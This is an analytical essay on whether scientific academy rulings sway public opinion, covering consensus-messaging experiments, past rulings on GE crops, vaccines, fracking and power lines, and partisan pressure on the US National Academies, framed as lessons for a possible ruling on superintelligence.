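| Less knowledgeable Republicans | +0.52 | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| More knowledgeable Democrats | +0.35 | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.21 |
| More knowledgeable Republicans | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.40 |

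The consensus statement alone raised belief among all groups except more knowledgeable Republicans. An attack eliminated the gain among less knowledgeable people of both parties, and neither a warning nor a correction restored it. More knowledgeable Democrats kept their gain despite the attack, perhaps because they could think of their own replies.

The fall among more knowledgeable Republicans is weak evidence that the statement backfired, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.86 to +0.16, which includes no effect and a small rise. But the statement seems to have affected more knowledgeable Republicans and Democrats differently. The two effects are 0.70 apart, with a standard error of √(0.178² + 0.261²) = 0.32, so chance would rarely produce a difference that large. However, only about 50 people in each of these groups saw any given set of messages, and researchers who compare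 many small groups will sometimes find a difference by chance.

This experiment also shows how the indirect effect on policy support can mislead. Among less knowledgeable Democrats, the consensus statement raised belief by 0.474, and each additional point of belief was associated with 0.063 more support for climate policy. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.03, compared with average support of 0.72 among members of this group who saw no message. Directly comparing policy support between those who saw the statement and those who saw no message gave a rise of 0.01, with a standard error of 0.04. The data are equally consistent with a small increase in policy support and with no increase.

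Warnings may have worked for fracking and nanotubes but failed for climate change because people had already heard attacks on climate science for years, and a warning is supposed to reach people before the attack. For an academy, this would mean publishing a ruling with, or after, a warning about what critics are likely to say.

### Dissenting scientists and party leaders

An academy can also weaken its own message by showing that its experts disagree. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes a survey experiment in which even modest scientific dissent lowered public support for environmental policy. On average, experiments find that telling people scientists disagree makes their attitudes less favourable by about 0.12 standard deviations but doesn't make the people reporting the disagreement seem less credible.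 Visible disagreement may therefore reduce persuasion by roughly as much as a consensus message increases it, although the two figures come from different studies of different outcomes.

This is awkward for the National Academies, which let any committee member publish a dissent. If two of fifteen members dissented from a report on superintelligence, opponents could quote them, even if both objected only to minor points. Suppressing dissent would be dishonest and might not work, since members can talk to journalists. Opponents can also create the impression of dissent even if no committee member dissents. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reports on a study that extends the gateway belief model to misinformation about how much scientists agree.

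Party leaders can make a scientific message more persuasive by endorsing it when it contradicts their party's usual position. In one American experiment on climate change, corrections from Republican politicians who spoke against their party's interest persuaded people to accept the scientific consensus more than corrections from other sources did. The size of this advantage depended on the recipient's party. The result matches the Bayesian argument that a source is most convincing when it goes against its own inclination. It also suggests that an "unsafe" ruling on AI would benefit from the support of politicians who usually oppose regulation.

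There is less experimental evidence on the opposite case, in which party leaders tell their supporters that the scientists are wrong. Bolsen listed attacks by partisan sources among the things still to be tested. An attack by a trusted leader would probably do more harm among the leader's own supporters than an anonymous one. It might even raise trust in the academy among the leader's opponents, as attacks on science seem to have done during Donald Trump's first term.

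### Whether identity blocks the message

Kahan's theory of cultural cognition implies that a consensus message should drive opposing groups further apart, because each group attends only to the evidence that suits it. van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, replies that this prediction has largely failed. International evidence published since then supports him. In the 27-country test, the messages had larger effects on people with right-leaning views and on people with less trust in climate scientists, because these groups had underestimated scientific agreement more. However, the test used online convenience samples rather than random samples, and climate change divides the parties less in many of the 27 countries than in the United States.

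The two sides have also argued over a single American dataset. In the main early experiment on the gateway belief model, 989 people saw consensus messages and a control group of only 115 saw none. Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and called the gateway an illusion. van der Linden and his co-authors replied that the messages had changed two of the four attitudes they measured. They blamed the small control group for the lack of a clear effect on the other two, which were belief that climate change is happening and support for public action. That explanation is reasonable, because groups of those sizes give a standard error of √(1/989 + 1/115), or about 0.10 standard deviations, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. It was therefore too small to show whether a typical consensus message works.

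Another possible obstacle is reactance, the resentment people feel when they think someone is pushing them towards an opinion. A 2019 experiment found that consensus messages provoked reactance, and that reactance was linked to lower support for climate policy. But Rode et al. (2022) point out that the experiment did not report the messages' total effect on policy support, and that other studies of reactance did not report effects on climate attitudes. The total effect matters because a message can annoy some readers and still persuade more people than it puts off. The average effect on belief is positive, so annoyance doesn't usually seem to outweigh persuasion.

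People who hear that nearly all scientists agree may also revise their opinion of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) tested this idea in a nationally representative survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, and argues that these judgments help explain why consensus messages work and why they work better on some people than on others. Some people may take near-unanimity as a sign that the scientists are competent, while others may suspect that they have agreed to suppress dissent. A unanimous academy report on a politically charged question could provoke either reaction.

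On the blog of his Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan accepts that scientists agree about climate change, citing the conclusions of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society among his reasons. His more durable objection is that effects found in experiments may not last in a public debate full of competing messages, in which people's opinions also show which side they are on. Someone in an experiment reads one message, often hears no reply, and answers questions a few minutes later, whereas a voter might see a headline about an academy's ruling once and then hear a favourite broadcaster criticize it every week for a year. In Bolsen and Druckman's climate experiment, one attack was enough to cancel the effect among less knowledgeable people, which suggests that Kahan is right to worry.

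The evidence so far supports van der Linden in that consensus messages don't backfire on average, but it also supports Kahan's doubt that they could end a partisan dispute. A message that moves both parties by 0.12 standard deviations leaves the gap between them unchanged, and even a somewhat larger effect on the right would close little of a wide gap. The more knowledgeable Republicans, who did not respond to the message in Bolsen and Druckman's experiment, probably also follow politics more closely than other Republicans, so their representatives may hear from them more often.

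## What happened to public opinion after earlier academy rulings

Experiments can't reproduce the way critics, politicians and later events shape opinion for years after a real ruling. Past rulings on genetically engineered crops (2016), vaccines and autism (2004), shale gas in Britain (2012) and power lines (1996) give a rough idea of the result. All four were reassuring, so they don't show how people respond to a warning.

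Opinion trends are weak evidence of a ruling's effect because there is no comparison group of similar people who lived through the same years without the ruling. If worry rises by 10 points after a reassuring report, it might have risen by 12 without the report. Governments also tend to ask for a ruling when a dispute is intensifying, so worry may already be growing when the academy starts work.

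Most polls would miss a modest effect. Gallup reports a margin of error of 4 points for its 2024 poll on vaccines, so a change between two such polls has a margin of almost 6 points. Consensus messages typically shift opinion by less than that in experiments, so an academy's ruling could shift opinion just as much without showing up in the polls.

### Genetically engineered crops

The 20-member committee behind the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) worked hard to be open. According to the report, the committee examined almost 900 publications, heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments. It set up a website where people could look up how the report dealt with those comments.

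They qualified their reassuring verdict on health. They acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect, and that no long-term study of human populations had addressed the question directly. They declined to generalize about genetic engineering as a whole because only two engineered traits were in wide use. They did not think that protecting health justified mandatory labels, but they called labelling a choice about values that technical assessments alone cannot settle.

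Journalists mostly repeated the National Academies' reassurance about genetically engineered crops. Pollack (2016) wrote in the New York Times article *Genetically Engineered Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* that the crops "appear to be safe to eat". Borenstein (2016), for the Associated Press, called them "generally safe" and added that they had not raised yields as much as promoters had promised. The campaign group Food & Water Watch had already attacked the National Academies over ties to the biotechnology industry, but hostile coverage doesn't explain why the report failed to calm people.

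Pew Research Center asked Americans whether genetically modified foods are better for people's health than other foods, worse, or neither. *The New Food Fights* (2016) reported that 39% said worse, and *Public Perspectives on Food Risks* (2018) reported 49%. In October 2019, Pew found that 51% said worse, 41% neither and 7% better.

The rise between 2016 and 2018 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each survey had an effective sample of only 500 people, the change would have a standard error of about 3 points. Pew's 2016 figure already included people who only leaned towards an answer, so the rise did not come from adding them later.

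However, Pew's 2016 survey is an imperfect baseline, because its interviews ran from 10 May to 6 June and the report came out on 17 May. If the headlines briefly calmed people, the 39% would be a little too low, and part of the later rise would be that calm wearing off. But too few people can have read the news and changed their minds for this to explain much of a 10-point rise.

The increase came mainly from people who knew little about science, judging by their answers to nine factual questions from Pew Research Center. Among those who knew a lot, 38% said in 2018 that modified foods were worse for health, only one point more than in 2016, according to Courthouse News. That 38% still disagreed with the National Academies two years after the report. People who know more science are also more likely to have heard of the report, so it may have kept their concern from rising, or they may have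 been harder to alarm.

Pollack mentions that Campbell Soup and General Mills were also starting to label products made with genetically engineered ingredients during this period, and Congress passed a national disclosure law in July 2016. Labels might worry shoppers by implying that there is something to disclose, or reassure them by giving them a choice.

### Vaccines and autism

The vaccine dispute began in 1998, when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues described 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms. For eight of them, parents or doctors linked the start of the behavioural problems to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Other critics blamed thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that manufacturers were then removing from routine childhood vaccines.

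The CDC and the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, to examine both theories. According to its *Immunization Safety Review* (2004), the committee started from a neutral position and could find that the evidence favoured accepting a causal link, favoured rejecting one, or was inadequate to decide.

In 2001 the committee rejected a link between the MMR vaccine and autism for the population as a whole, but did not rule one out in a small number of children. It called the evidence on thimerosal inadequate. By May 2004 it had 14 large studies of MMR and five of thimerosal that found no association, according to the National Academies' *MMR Vaccine and Thimerosal-Containing Vaccines Are Not Associated With Autism* (2004). The committee now favoured rejecting both theories and advised spending autism research money on more promising ideas.

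Physicians' groups welcomed the report (Landers 2004). The National Autism Association, which supports affected families, rejected it the same day in a statement carried by Infection Control Today. The association attributed the verdict to an "admitted fear of an undermined vaccination program". It objected that the committee had relied on a CDC study whose author worked for a vaccine manufacturer, and had dismissed research by Mark and David Geier that linked thimerosal to a sixfold risk of autism. The committee had reviewed the Geiers' work and judged its results uninterpretable because of serious flaws.

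This was mostly an attack on the committee's motives. The way the study was set up made the attack easier and would not have reassured people who already suspected a cover-up. The CDC promotes vaccination, helped pay for the study, and belonged to the group of agencies that chose which theories the committee would examine.

Gallup first asked about autism in 2015, eleven years after the report, so its series can't show what people believed beforehand. Gallup did ask other questions about vaccines in 2001. The figures are percentages of US adults.

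| Survey | Vaccinating children is extremely or very important | Vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases | Have heard a great deal or a fair amount about disadvantages | Certain vaccines cause autism | They do not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 94 | 6 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 84 | 9 | 73 | 6 | 41 | 52 |
| 2019 | 84 | 11 | 79 | 10 | 45 | 46 |
| 2024 | 69 | 20 | 63 | 13 | 36 | 51 |

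Between 2001 and 2015, the share of people who thought vaccination was very important fell, and the share who had heard about its disadvantages nearly doubled. Neither the report nor The Lancet's 2010 retraction of Wakefield's paper stopped doubts from spreading, though the report may have slowed their spread.

Few people believe the theory the committee rejected. The most common answer in each of Gallup's surveys has been "unsure", so neither the academy nor its critics have persuaded most of the public.

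Part of this uncertainty comes from how the polls word their questions. Gallup asks about "certain vaccines" and offers "unsure" as an answer. *New poll on vaccines and autism* (Simpson, 2026) describes an August 2026 poll in which 68% of adults rejected a link, almost twice Gallup's figure from two years earlier. KFF (2026) asks whether MMR vaccines "have been proven" to cause autism, and lets people answer "definitely" or "probably" true or false. In May 2026, two-thirds of adults had heard this claim. Fewer than one in ten thought it definitely true, and at least half chose "probably" true or "probably" false.

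Pollsters also disagree about the recent trend. KFF found no notable change over the past few years in views of the claim linking vaccines to autism. SSRS, the polling firm that ran an Annenberg survey in August 2025, reported that significantly fewer people rejected a link than in earlier years. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who say vaccines are not a cause fell by 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, more than the margin of error for a change.

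People who are unsure about vaccines mostly still vaccinate their children. In the 2024–25 school year, 92.5% of kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine, below the national target of 95%, according to CIDRAP News' *New US poll identifies large 'malleable middle' on vaccine misinformation* (2026). School requirements help, and 77% of adults support them, according to *One Year In* (2026) by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. But KFF found that 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed vaccines thought the autism claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 30% of those whose children were up to date. Some of those parents may have skipped vaccines because they believed the claim, and others may have come to believe it afterwards.

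### How vaccines became a partisan issue

Vaccines were not a partisan issue when the Institute of Medicine reported. In 2001, 62% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children, according to Gallup's *Far Fewer in U.S. Regard Childhood Vaccinations as Important*. Each figure includes independents who lean towards that party. The Republican share fell to 52% by 2019 and 26% by 2024, while the Democratic share hardly changed.

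The parties also moved apart on the question the committee had answered. In 2019, 55% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said vaccines do not cause autism, according to News & Review's *Dangerous claim lingers*. Gallup's 2024 figures were 59% and 20%. Most Republicans who no longer rejected a link were unsure rather than convinced of one, since 60% of all Republicans said they were unsure.

Gallup's analysts think this change reflects doubts about COVID-19 vaccines spreading to older vaccines. In 2021, 90% of Democratic parents but only 19% of Republican parents said they would have a young child vaccinated against COVID-19. More publicity about harms cannot explain the change, because the share of people who had heard about the disadvantages of vaccines fell by more than 10 points in both parties between 2019 and 2024. Many Republicans seem to have changed which authorities they believed,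 and their view of a question the academy had answered almost two decades earlier changed too.

Doubt has eased slightly since then, or at least stopped growing. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that just over seven in ten adults support childhood vaccination. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) gives the figure as 72%, up from 69% in 2024, a change within the margin of error. Walker also writes that only 27% of Republicans call vaccination extremely or very important, but this is almost certainly the share who chose "extremely" alone. In 2024, 26% of Republicans chose "extremely" and 52% chose either "extremely" or "very".

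Not every measure shows a long decline. In the Harvard and de Beaumont series, the share of adults nationwide who call childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, then fell to 57% in 2026, close to its level before the pandemic.

Official messages have also changed. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) calls this claim false. In 2026 Donald Trump issued an executive order that called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots, according to KFF (2026). Polls from these years reflect the effect of such messages as well as any remaining influence of the 2004 report.

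That influence is probably small, because people miss even prominent health news. On 2 August 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told parents to have their children vaccinated against measles. Two days later, Annenberg began surveying more than 1,900 adults. *About 1 in 3 Americans Say RFK Jr. Recommends Measles Vaccine* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that 31% said Kennedy recommends the vaccine, 29% said he doesn't and 40% weren't sure. Measles cases were at their highest level in decades, and Kennedy is far better known than any academy committee. His earlier criticism of vaccines may have confused people, but many had evidently not heard his latest advice.

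### Shale gas in Britain

In 2011, drilling set off small earthquakes near Blackpool in north-west England, and the British government suspended fracking for shale gas. Its chief scientific adviser asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the risks. In June 2012 the two academies concluded that operators could manage the risks to health, safety and the environment, as long as they followed best practice and regulators enforced it. The academies did not assess how burning the gas would affect the climate.

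The government lifted the suspension that December, but environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth continued to oppose fracking. The academies' review did not cover their objections on climate grounds.

The government's Public Attitudes Tracker, a regular national survey, first measured support for fracking in December 2013, 18 months after the report and a few months after large protests at a drilling site in Balcombe, Sussex. In that survey, 27% supported fracking, 21% opposed it and about half did neither. By March 2019, support had fallen to 12% and opposition had risen to 40%.

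The tracker measured support for fracking, not belief in the academies' finding. A person could accept that good regulation would make fracking safe and still oppose it, either because they doubted that Britain would regulate it well or because of climate change. The parties had also taken sides by then. David Cameron's Conservative-led government promoted shale gas, and in 2016 the Labour Party promised to ban fracking. Further tremors in Lancashire in 2018 probably hardened opposition. Supporters could say that regulators had stopped work after the tremors, as the academies advised, but opponents could cite the same tremors as proof that the risk was real.

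### Power lines

Worry seems to have faded in only one of the four cases, that of power lines. Some studies from 1979 onwards linked childhood leukaemia to living near power lines, and the journalist Paul Brodeur popularised the idea in the New Yorker in 1989. In October 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, the part of the National Academies that then did most of their studies, concluded that the evidence did not show that electric and magnetic fields in homes were a health hazard.

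The verdict on power lines was less clear-cut than the one on vaccines. The committee accepted that children living near certain kinds of power line had a somewhat higher rate of leukaemia, but could not explain why. It noted that researchers did not find the same link when they measured the fields inside the homes. Campaigners could fairly say the committee had left a question open.

The dispute nevertheless faded from American news over the following years. No published poll seems to have asked Americans the same question about power lines before and after the report, so nobody knows how much worry fell, or when. A large National Cancer Institute study published in 1997 also found little evidence of a link and may have contributed as much to the decline as the report did. Attention may also have shifted to mobile phones. In 2002, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed these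 magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic", but that did not revive the alarm in the United States.

### Whether it mattered who had taken sides

Public opinion did not follow the academy ruling in any of the three cases with polling. Worry about genetically modified food rose within two years, British opinion turned against fracking, and Americans remained unsure whether vaccines cause autism. These results do not show that the rulings backfired. Most people probably never heard of the reports, other events better explain each change, and consensus messages rarely backfire in experiments.

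A reassuring ruling can fail even without partisan conflict. Concern about modified food grew although the issue never divided the American parties much. The parties can also agree at the time of a ruling and divide later. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of vaccines in the early 2000s, and the large split came only after the pandemic. Nearly all of that change was in one party, whereas concern about modified food had grown mainly among people who knew little about science.

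Campaigners opposed all four technologies, so the existence of a campaign can't explain why power lines turned out differently. One possible reason is that people can avoid modified food or refuse a vaccine, but can hardly avoid living near electric wiring. Shops sell an alternative to modified food, and its makers profit from advertising the difference. In Pew's 2016 survey, 40% of Americans said that some or most of what they ate was organic, and three-quarters of that group thought organic food was healthier. Paying extra for food without modified ingredients reminds shoppers of the risk every week and gives them a reason to keep believing in it, while an academy's report gives them a reason to stop only on the day it makes the news.

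## How politicians use, reject and put pressure on academies

Most voters hear little or nothing about an academy's report, but people in government can use it for years or try to discredit it. American researchers have measured how often each party's documents cite science, and two recent disputes over climate change show what can happen when an academy's findings conflict with a government's plans.

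### How often each party cites research

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) counted references to scientific papers in two collections of American policy documents, both ending in 2021. The first held 49,345 documents from congressional committees, with reports since 1995 and hearing records since 2001. The second held 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning.

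Both parties cite science more than they used to. The share of documents with at least one scientific reference rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. But documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, after allowing for the year and the committee. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

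These ratios may make the gap between the parties seem larger than it is, because they come from logistic regression, which usually compares odds, not percentages. If 25% of Republican committees' documents cited science, odds 1.8 times as high would put the Democratic share at 37.5%, not 45%.

The researchers also followed the same committees as they changed hands, which gives better evidence than simply comparing the parties. A committee that passed from Republican to Democratic control gained an average of 196 scientific references over the next two-year Congress, relative to committees that hadn't switched. However, all the committees in a chamber change hands together, so the comparison is largely between the House and the Senate, and anything else that changed in only one of them could distort the result.

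The party difference was largest in the House and in hearing documents, which include witnesses' prepared statements. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so part of the difference probably comes from which witnesses each party invites rather than what its politicians read.

The parties also cite different papers. Of the papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, 31% were cited by both parties, compared with an expected 59% if party made no difference. For example, when a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each wrote about the minimum wage, the first mostly cited research on who gains from a higher minimum, and the second mostly cited research on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both reports. An academy's consensus study is meant to bring such evidence together, but neither side has to cite it.

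How often the two sides cite the same research depends on the subject. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both sides had cited only 6.7% of the papers with two or more policy citations, about half the rate expected by chance. Shared citations were fairly common on health care costs and public finance, and rare on climate change, inequality and race. In computer science they reached only 20% to 25% of the expected rate, although few of the citing policy documents can have been about advanced AI. Papers cited by both sides tended to be older, which may mean the parties agree on a finding only after evidence has built up.

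Furnas and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the difference in how much science the parties cite. The difference remained when they compared documents on the same issues, so the parties' different priorities can't fully explain it. Republicans didn't seem to rely more on witnesses from outside universities and research bodies, and the difference was no larger on highly politicized issues, where hearings are more likely to be for show. They could not rule out that scientists, most of whom vote Democratic, study questions that interest Democrats more than Republicans. Two of the project's four funders, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, are progressive organizations, but the data and code are public, so sceptics can check the results.

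### How far political professionals trust the National Academies

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials, lobbyists, political journalists and judges. Unlike the public pollsters, they asked about the National Academies by name and reported the answers by party. They also asked about the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a membership organization that publishes Science, the journal where the study appeared. The figures are percentages.

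| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely or partially trust scientists to create unbiased and accurate knowledge | 96.0 | 63.7 | 32.3 |
| Completely trust them to do so | 44.1 | 9.9 | 34.2 |
| National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy | 61.2 | 22.8 | 38.4 |
| AAAS "very trustworthy" on public policy | 40.7 | 8.2 | 32.5 |

The partisan gap over the National Academies is wide, but Republicans were almost three times as likely to give the top rating to the Academies as to the AAAS. This may be because the AAAS campaigns more openly for scientists' interests. If so, some Republican professionals distinguish between advisers and advocates. The article reports only the share of people who gave each body the top rating, so it doesn't show how many Republicans found the Academies somewhat trustworthy.

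In both parties, the professionals trusted scientists more than the party's likely voters did. A Republican staff member who believed an academy's ruling might therefore work for a politician whose voters didn't. Most of the people surveyed did not hold elected office, and the survey took place before the Academies' two climate disputes.

### Studies that Congress and agencies ask for

Politicians of both parties have continued to request academy studies, often by writing them into law. Gallagher Law Library (2009) describes a report on forensic science that Congress had required. The committee found that several forensic disciplines needed major changes to make their results reliable, and that judges and lawyers often lacked the expertise to evaluate them. But Congress never created the independent forensic science institute that the committee recommended.

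An earlier forensic study had a more direct effect. The FBI asked a National Academies committee to examine its practice of matching bullets by the chemical composition of their lead. In 2004 the committee criticized how the FBI's experts presented such matches in court, and the FBI gave up the method the following year. The FBI could do this on its own and at little cost, whereas a new institute needed legislation and money. Acting on a ruling about superintelligence would be more like creating the institute, since it would take legislation and impose large costs on someone.

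Politicians who request a study also find it harder to complain that the academy should not have conducted it. The National Academies lacked that protection when they reviewed the evidence on greenhouse gases on their own initiative.

### The review of the endangerment finding

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate vehicle emissions that it judges to endanger public health or welfare. In 2009 the agency made that judgment about greenhouse gases, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal climate regulations. On 29 July 2025, under Donald Trump, the EPA proposed to rescind the finding. The proposal drew on a new report for the Department of Energy by five researchers who question the mainstream view of climate change.

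Nine days later, the National Academies announced a fast-track review of the evidence. No agency had requested the review, and the National Academies funded it themselves. The committee reported on 17 September, within six weeks, so that the EPA could consider its findings along with public comments. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and "has stood the test of time", as quoted in *Credible Climate Planning*, and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

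The government thus had a rival expert report before the academy committee had met. On the day the Academies published their report, a federal judge rebuked the Department of Energy for preparing the rival one in secret, without following transparency laws, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. The department argued that those laws didn't apply to a review of scientific literature.

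A voter who heard about both reports might conclude that scientists disagree, and the Academies did little to prevent this. *Credible Climate Planning* points out that the Academies' committee mentioned the department's report only briefly, did not discuss its content, and cited no research by its authors or other contrarians. The committee may have thought the report too weak to deserve more attention. But someone who found the department's report persuasive would not learn from the Academies what was wrong with it.

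James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into the review on 3 September 2025, two weeks before its publication. A year later, after receiving nearly 1,500 pages of documents, he wrote to Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, accusing the Academies of preparing a biased review to provide "ammunition" for lawsuits against the EPA (Comer, 2026).

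Some of his evidence is embarrassing for the Academies. Marcia McNutt, then president, sought money for the review from a fund named after her predecessor Ralph Cicerone and his wife, Carol. In an email to Carol Cicerone, she called the Department of Energy's report "very biased" and its authors "a handful of climate deniers". She also wrote that repeal would end federal investment in reducing carbon dioxide. McNutt did not sit on the committee, but the academy's president approves provisional committee lists, so her opinion of one side's experts matters.

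The Academies' staff had promised that the committee would exclude people who had taken strong public positions that could seem politically driven. Comer says several members had made extensive public statements that matched the eventual findings. The Academies also rejected one climate scientist as a member because of possible bias, but then chose her as a reviewer. The two decisions are compatible, though they look bad together, because a reviewer doesn't write the report or decide its conclusions.

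Other parts of the case are weaker. Comer says the Academies had settled on the answer in advance, because the press release announcing the review called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". But his own footnote cites the release of 17 September for that phrase, and that release announced the finished report. He also objects that staff named Congress and the courts among the review's intended audiences. Advisers normally want lawmakers to read their reports, although naming the courts gives his complaint about lawsuits some support.

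The inquiry also challenges the privacy of committee deliberations. The Academies refused to hand over minutes of closed meetings and staff discussions of members' possible conflicts of interest, claiming privilege and First Amendment protection. Comer replied that Congress created the institution and may see any of its internal documents. He demanded the remaining documents by 11 September 2026 and warned that he might use "compulsory process", usually a subpoena. His letter reproduces part of one member's confidential disclosure form. Experts who saw that might be less willing to serve on a controversial committee or speak frankly on one.

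Other Republicans joined in, including Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee. In April 2026, he questioned the review's "composition, objectivity, and funding" and its compressed timetable (Guillén, 2026, *House Republicans target National Academies climate report*).

By then the EPA had rescinded the endangerment finding. It did so in February 2026, mainly on the legal ground that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. The Academies' conclusion about the science did not save the policy that rested on it. That conclusion may have encouraged the EPA to choose a legal argument over a scientific one, but the judge's criticism of the Department of Energy gave the EPA another reason to do so. A government that wanted to end a ban on superintelligence could similarly argue that the law behind the ban was invalid, without disputing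 an "unsafe" ruling.

### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

The second dispute concerned the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which helps judges understand scientific questions in court. The National Academies produce it with the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 and was the first to include a chapter on climate science. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University wrote the chapter.

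The chapter mattered because cities, counties and states had brought nearly two dozen lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, with billions of dollars at stake. The chapter covered basic topics such as the greenhouse effect, and attribution science, which estimates how much more likely or severe climate change has made particular disasters. Plaintiffs could use such estimates to argue that a company's emissions contributed to their losses.

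Republican pressure on the Federal Judicial Center had already begun. On 14 January 2026 the House Judiciary Committee (2026) wrote to the center about its possible coordination with the Environmental Law Institute, a nonprofit that runs climate seminars for judges. On 29 January Republican state attorneys general, led by John McCuskey of West Virginia, objected to the chapter. Four days later, 22 attorneys general urged Congress to investigate the center and consider cutting its funding.

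The center told McCuskey on 6 February that it had removed the chapter (some news reports say January). It gave no further explanation, according to a defence of the chapter from the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law (2026), the Columbia centre where Wentz works. The removal came eight days after the attorneys general's letter, leaving little time to re-examine the science.

The National Academies at first refused to do the same. In a letter issued by the Montana Department of Justice (2026), 21 attorneys general asked them on 19 February to take down their own copy. McNutt answered a week later that the whole manual would stay on the academy's website. Supporters of the chapter welcomed her answer. Hank Greely, a Stanford professor who co-wrote the manual's neuroscience chapter, called the center's decision "absurd" in Inside Climate News' *Scientists, Engineers and Legal Experts Condemn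 Partisan Attack on Scientific Reference Manual* (2026).

The critics then targeted the Academies' federal funding. In a letter of 11 March, the Nebraska Attorney General (2026) and others complained that the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, had not acted on alleged violations of its grant conditions. Clark reports that they asked the Trump administration to revoke grants to the Academies and the Federal Judicial Center. In May, House Republicans asked the White House budget director and the transportation secretary to investigate whether the Academies should be "suspended or debarred from all federal funding".

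Debarment shuts an organization out of new federal contracts and grants, usually for up to three years. It is meant to protect the government from irresponsible partners, not to punish them, and an agency official has to justify it with evidence. Debarment would be severe for the National Academies because federal agencies pay for most of their studies.

Meanwhile, the Academies were preparing a separate report on attribution science. House Science Committee (2026) members also alleged conflicts of interest on the committee writing that report, and cited the judges' manual as a related scandal. In June, *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) described efforts by the oil industry's allies to undermine the report before its release. The report appeared in mid-July. According to SEEC's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal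 fight* (2026), scientists and Democrats welcomed it as support for the claim that fossil fuel companies had made disasters worse, while the industry and Republicans questioned the motives behind it.

Within days, on 19 July, Trump attacked the judges' manual on social media as "fraudulent, biased, and misleading". Inside Climate News' *Trump Lashes Out at National Academies of Sciences Over Climate Guide* notes that he offered no evidence of fraud. He ordered officials in charge of federal grants and contracts to review the Academies' funding. A summary in SEJ's *Trump Threatens National Academies With Debarment. Here's What It Is* (2026) calls him a major new supporter of the oil industry's yearslong campaign against the Academies' climate work.

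The Academies took the chapter down on 7 August, 19 days after Trump's post. They said that questions about how they had produced it called for an independent review, and that the chapter would stay off their website during the review. In *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026), the National Academies said that the review would examine their own procedures and was "not about the validity of climate science".

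They did not say who would conduct the review. A spokesperson expected it to finish by the fall, but the National Academy of Sciences did not announce its start until 15 October. As of early December 2026, the Academies do not appear to have published a result.

No agency appears to have announced a decision on debarment. The case was still open in late September, when Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026) quoted the lawyer David Robbins as saying that debarment "gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion". If debarred, the Academies could argue that the deciding official had followed the president's view instead of judging the evidence.

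Congressional Republicans kept up the pressure. The House Judiciary Committee's *A Climate of Bias* (2026) announced a hearing for 19 November on environmental groups' efforts to influence judges. The listed witnesses were McCuskey and a research director from a policy institute at the University of Texas.

### What the critics and defenders of the chapter say

The critics mainly complain that people with a stake in climate lawsuits shaped a chapter meant for neutral judges. Their best evidence concerns Michael Burger, a lawyer who directs the Sabin Center and also works with Sher Edling, the firm representing most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. Pielke, a longtime critic of claims that link disasters to climate change, describes emails that House Judiciary Committee investigators released on 30 September 2026.

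According to those emails, an adviser at the National Academies invited Burger in December 2022 to write the chapter and suggested that he base it on a law review article he had written with Wentz and Horton. Burger disclosed his work on the lawsuits. In March 2023 the committee of judges and scientists overseeing the manual decided it would be "inadvisable" for him to be an author. It kept his two co-authors but warned them that bias might surface in their discussion of attribution. Burger kept helping with drafting and editing, in his own words "behind the scenes".

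Pielke had earlier calculated that more than 40% of the text in the sections on attributing extreme weather came from the 2020 article, word for word or lightly reworded. Wentz and Horton had co-written that article and cited it in a footnote, so they were partly reusing their own work. The larger problem is that the oversight committee had excluded Burger to protect the chapter's reputation, and readers could not tell that he was still involved.

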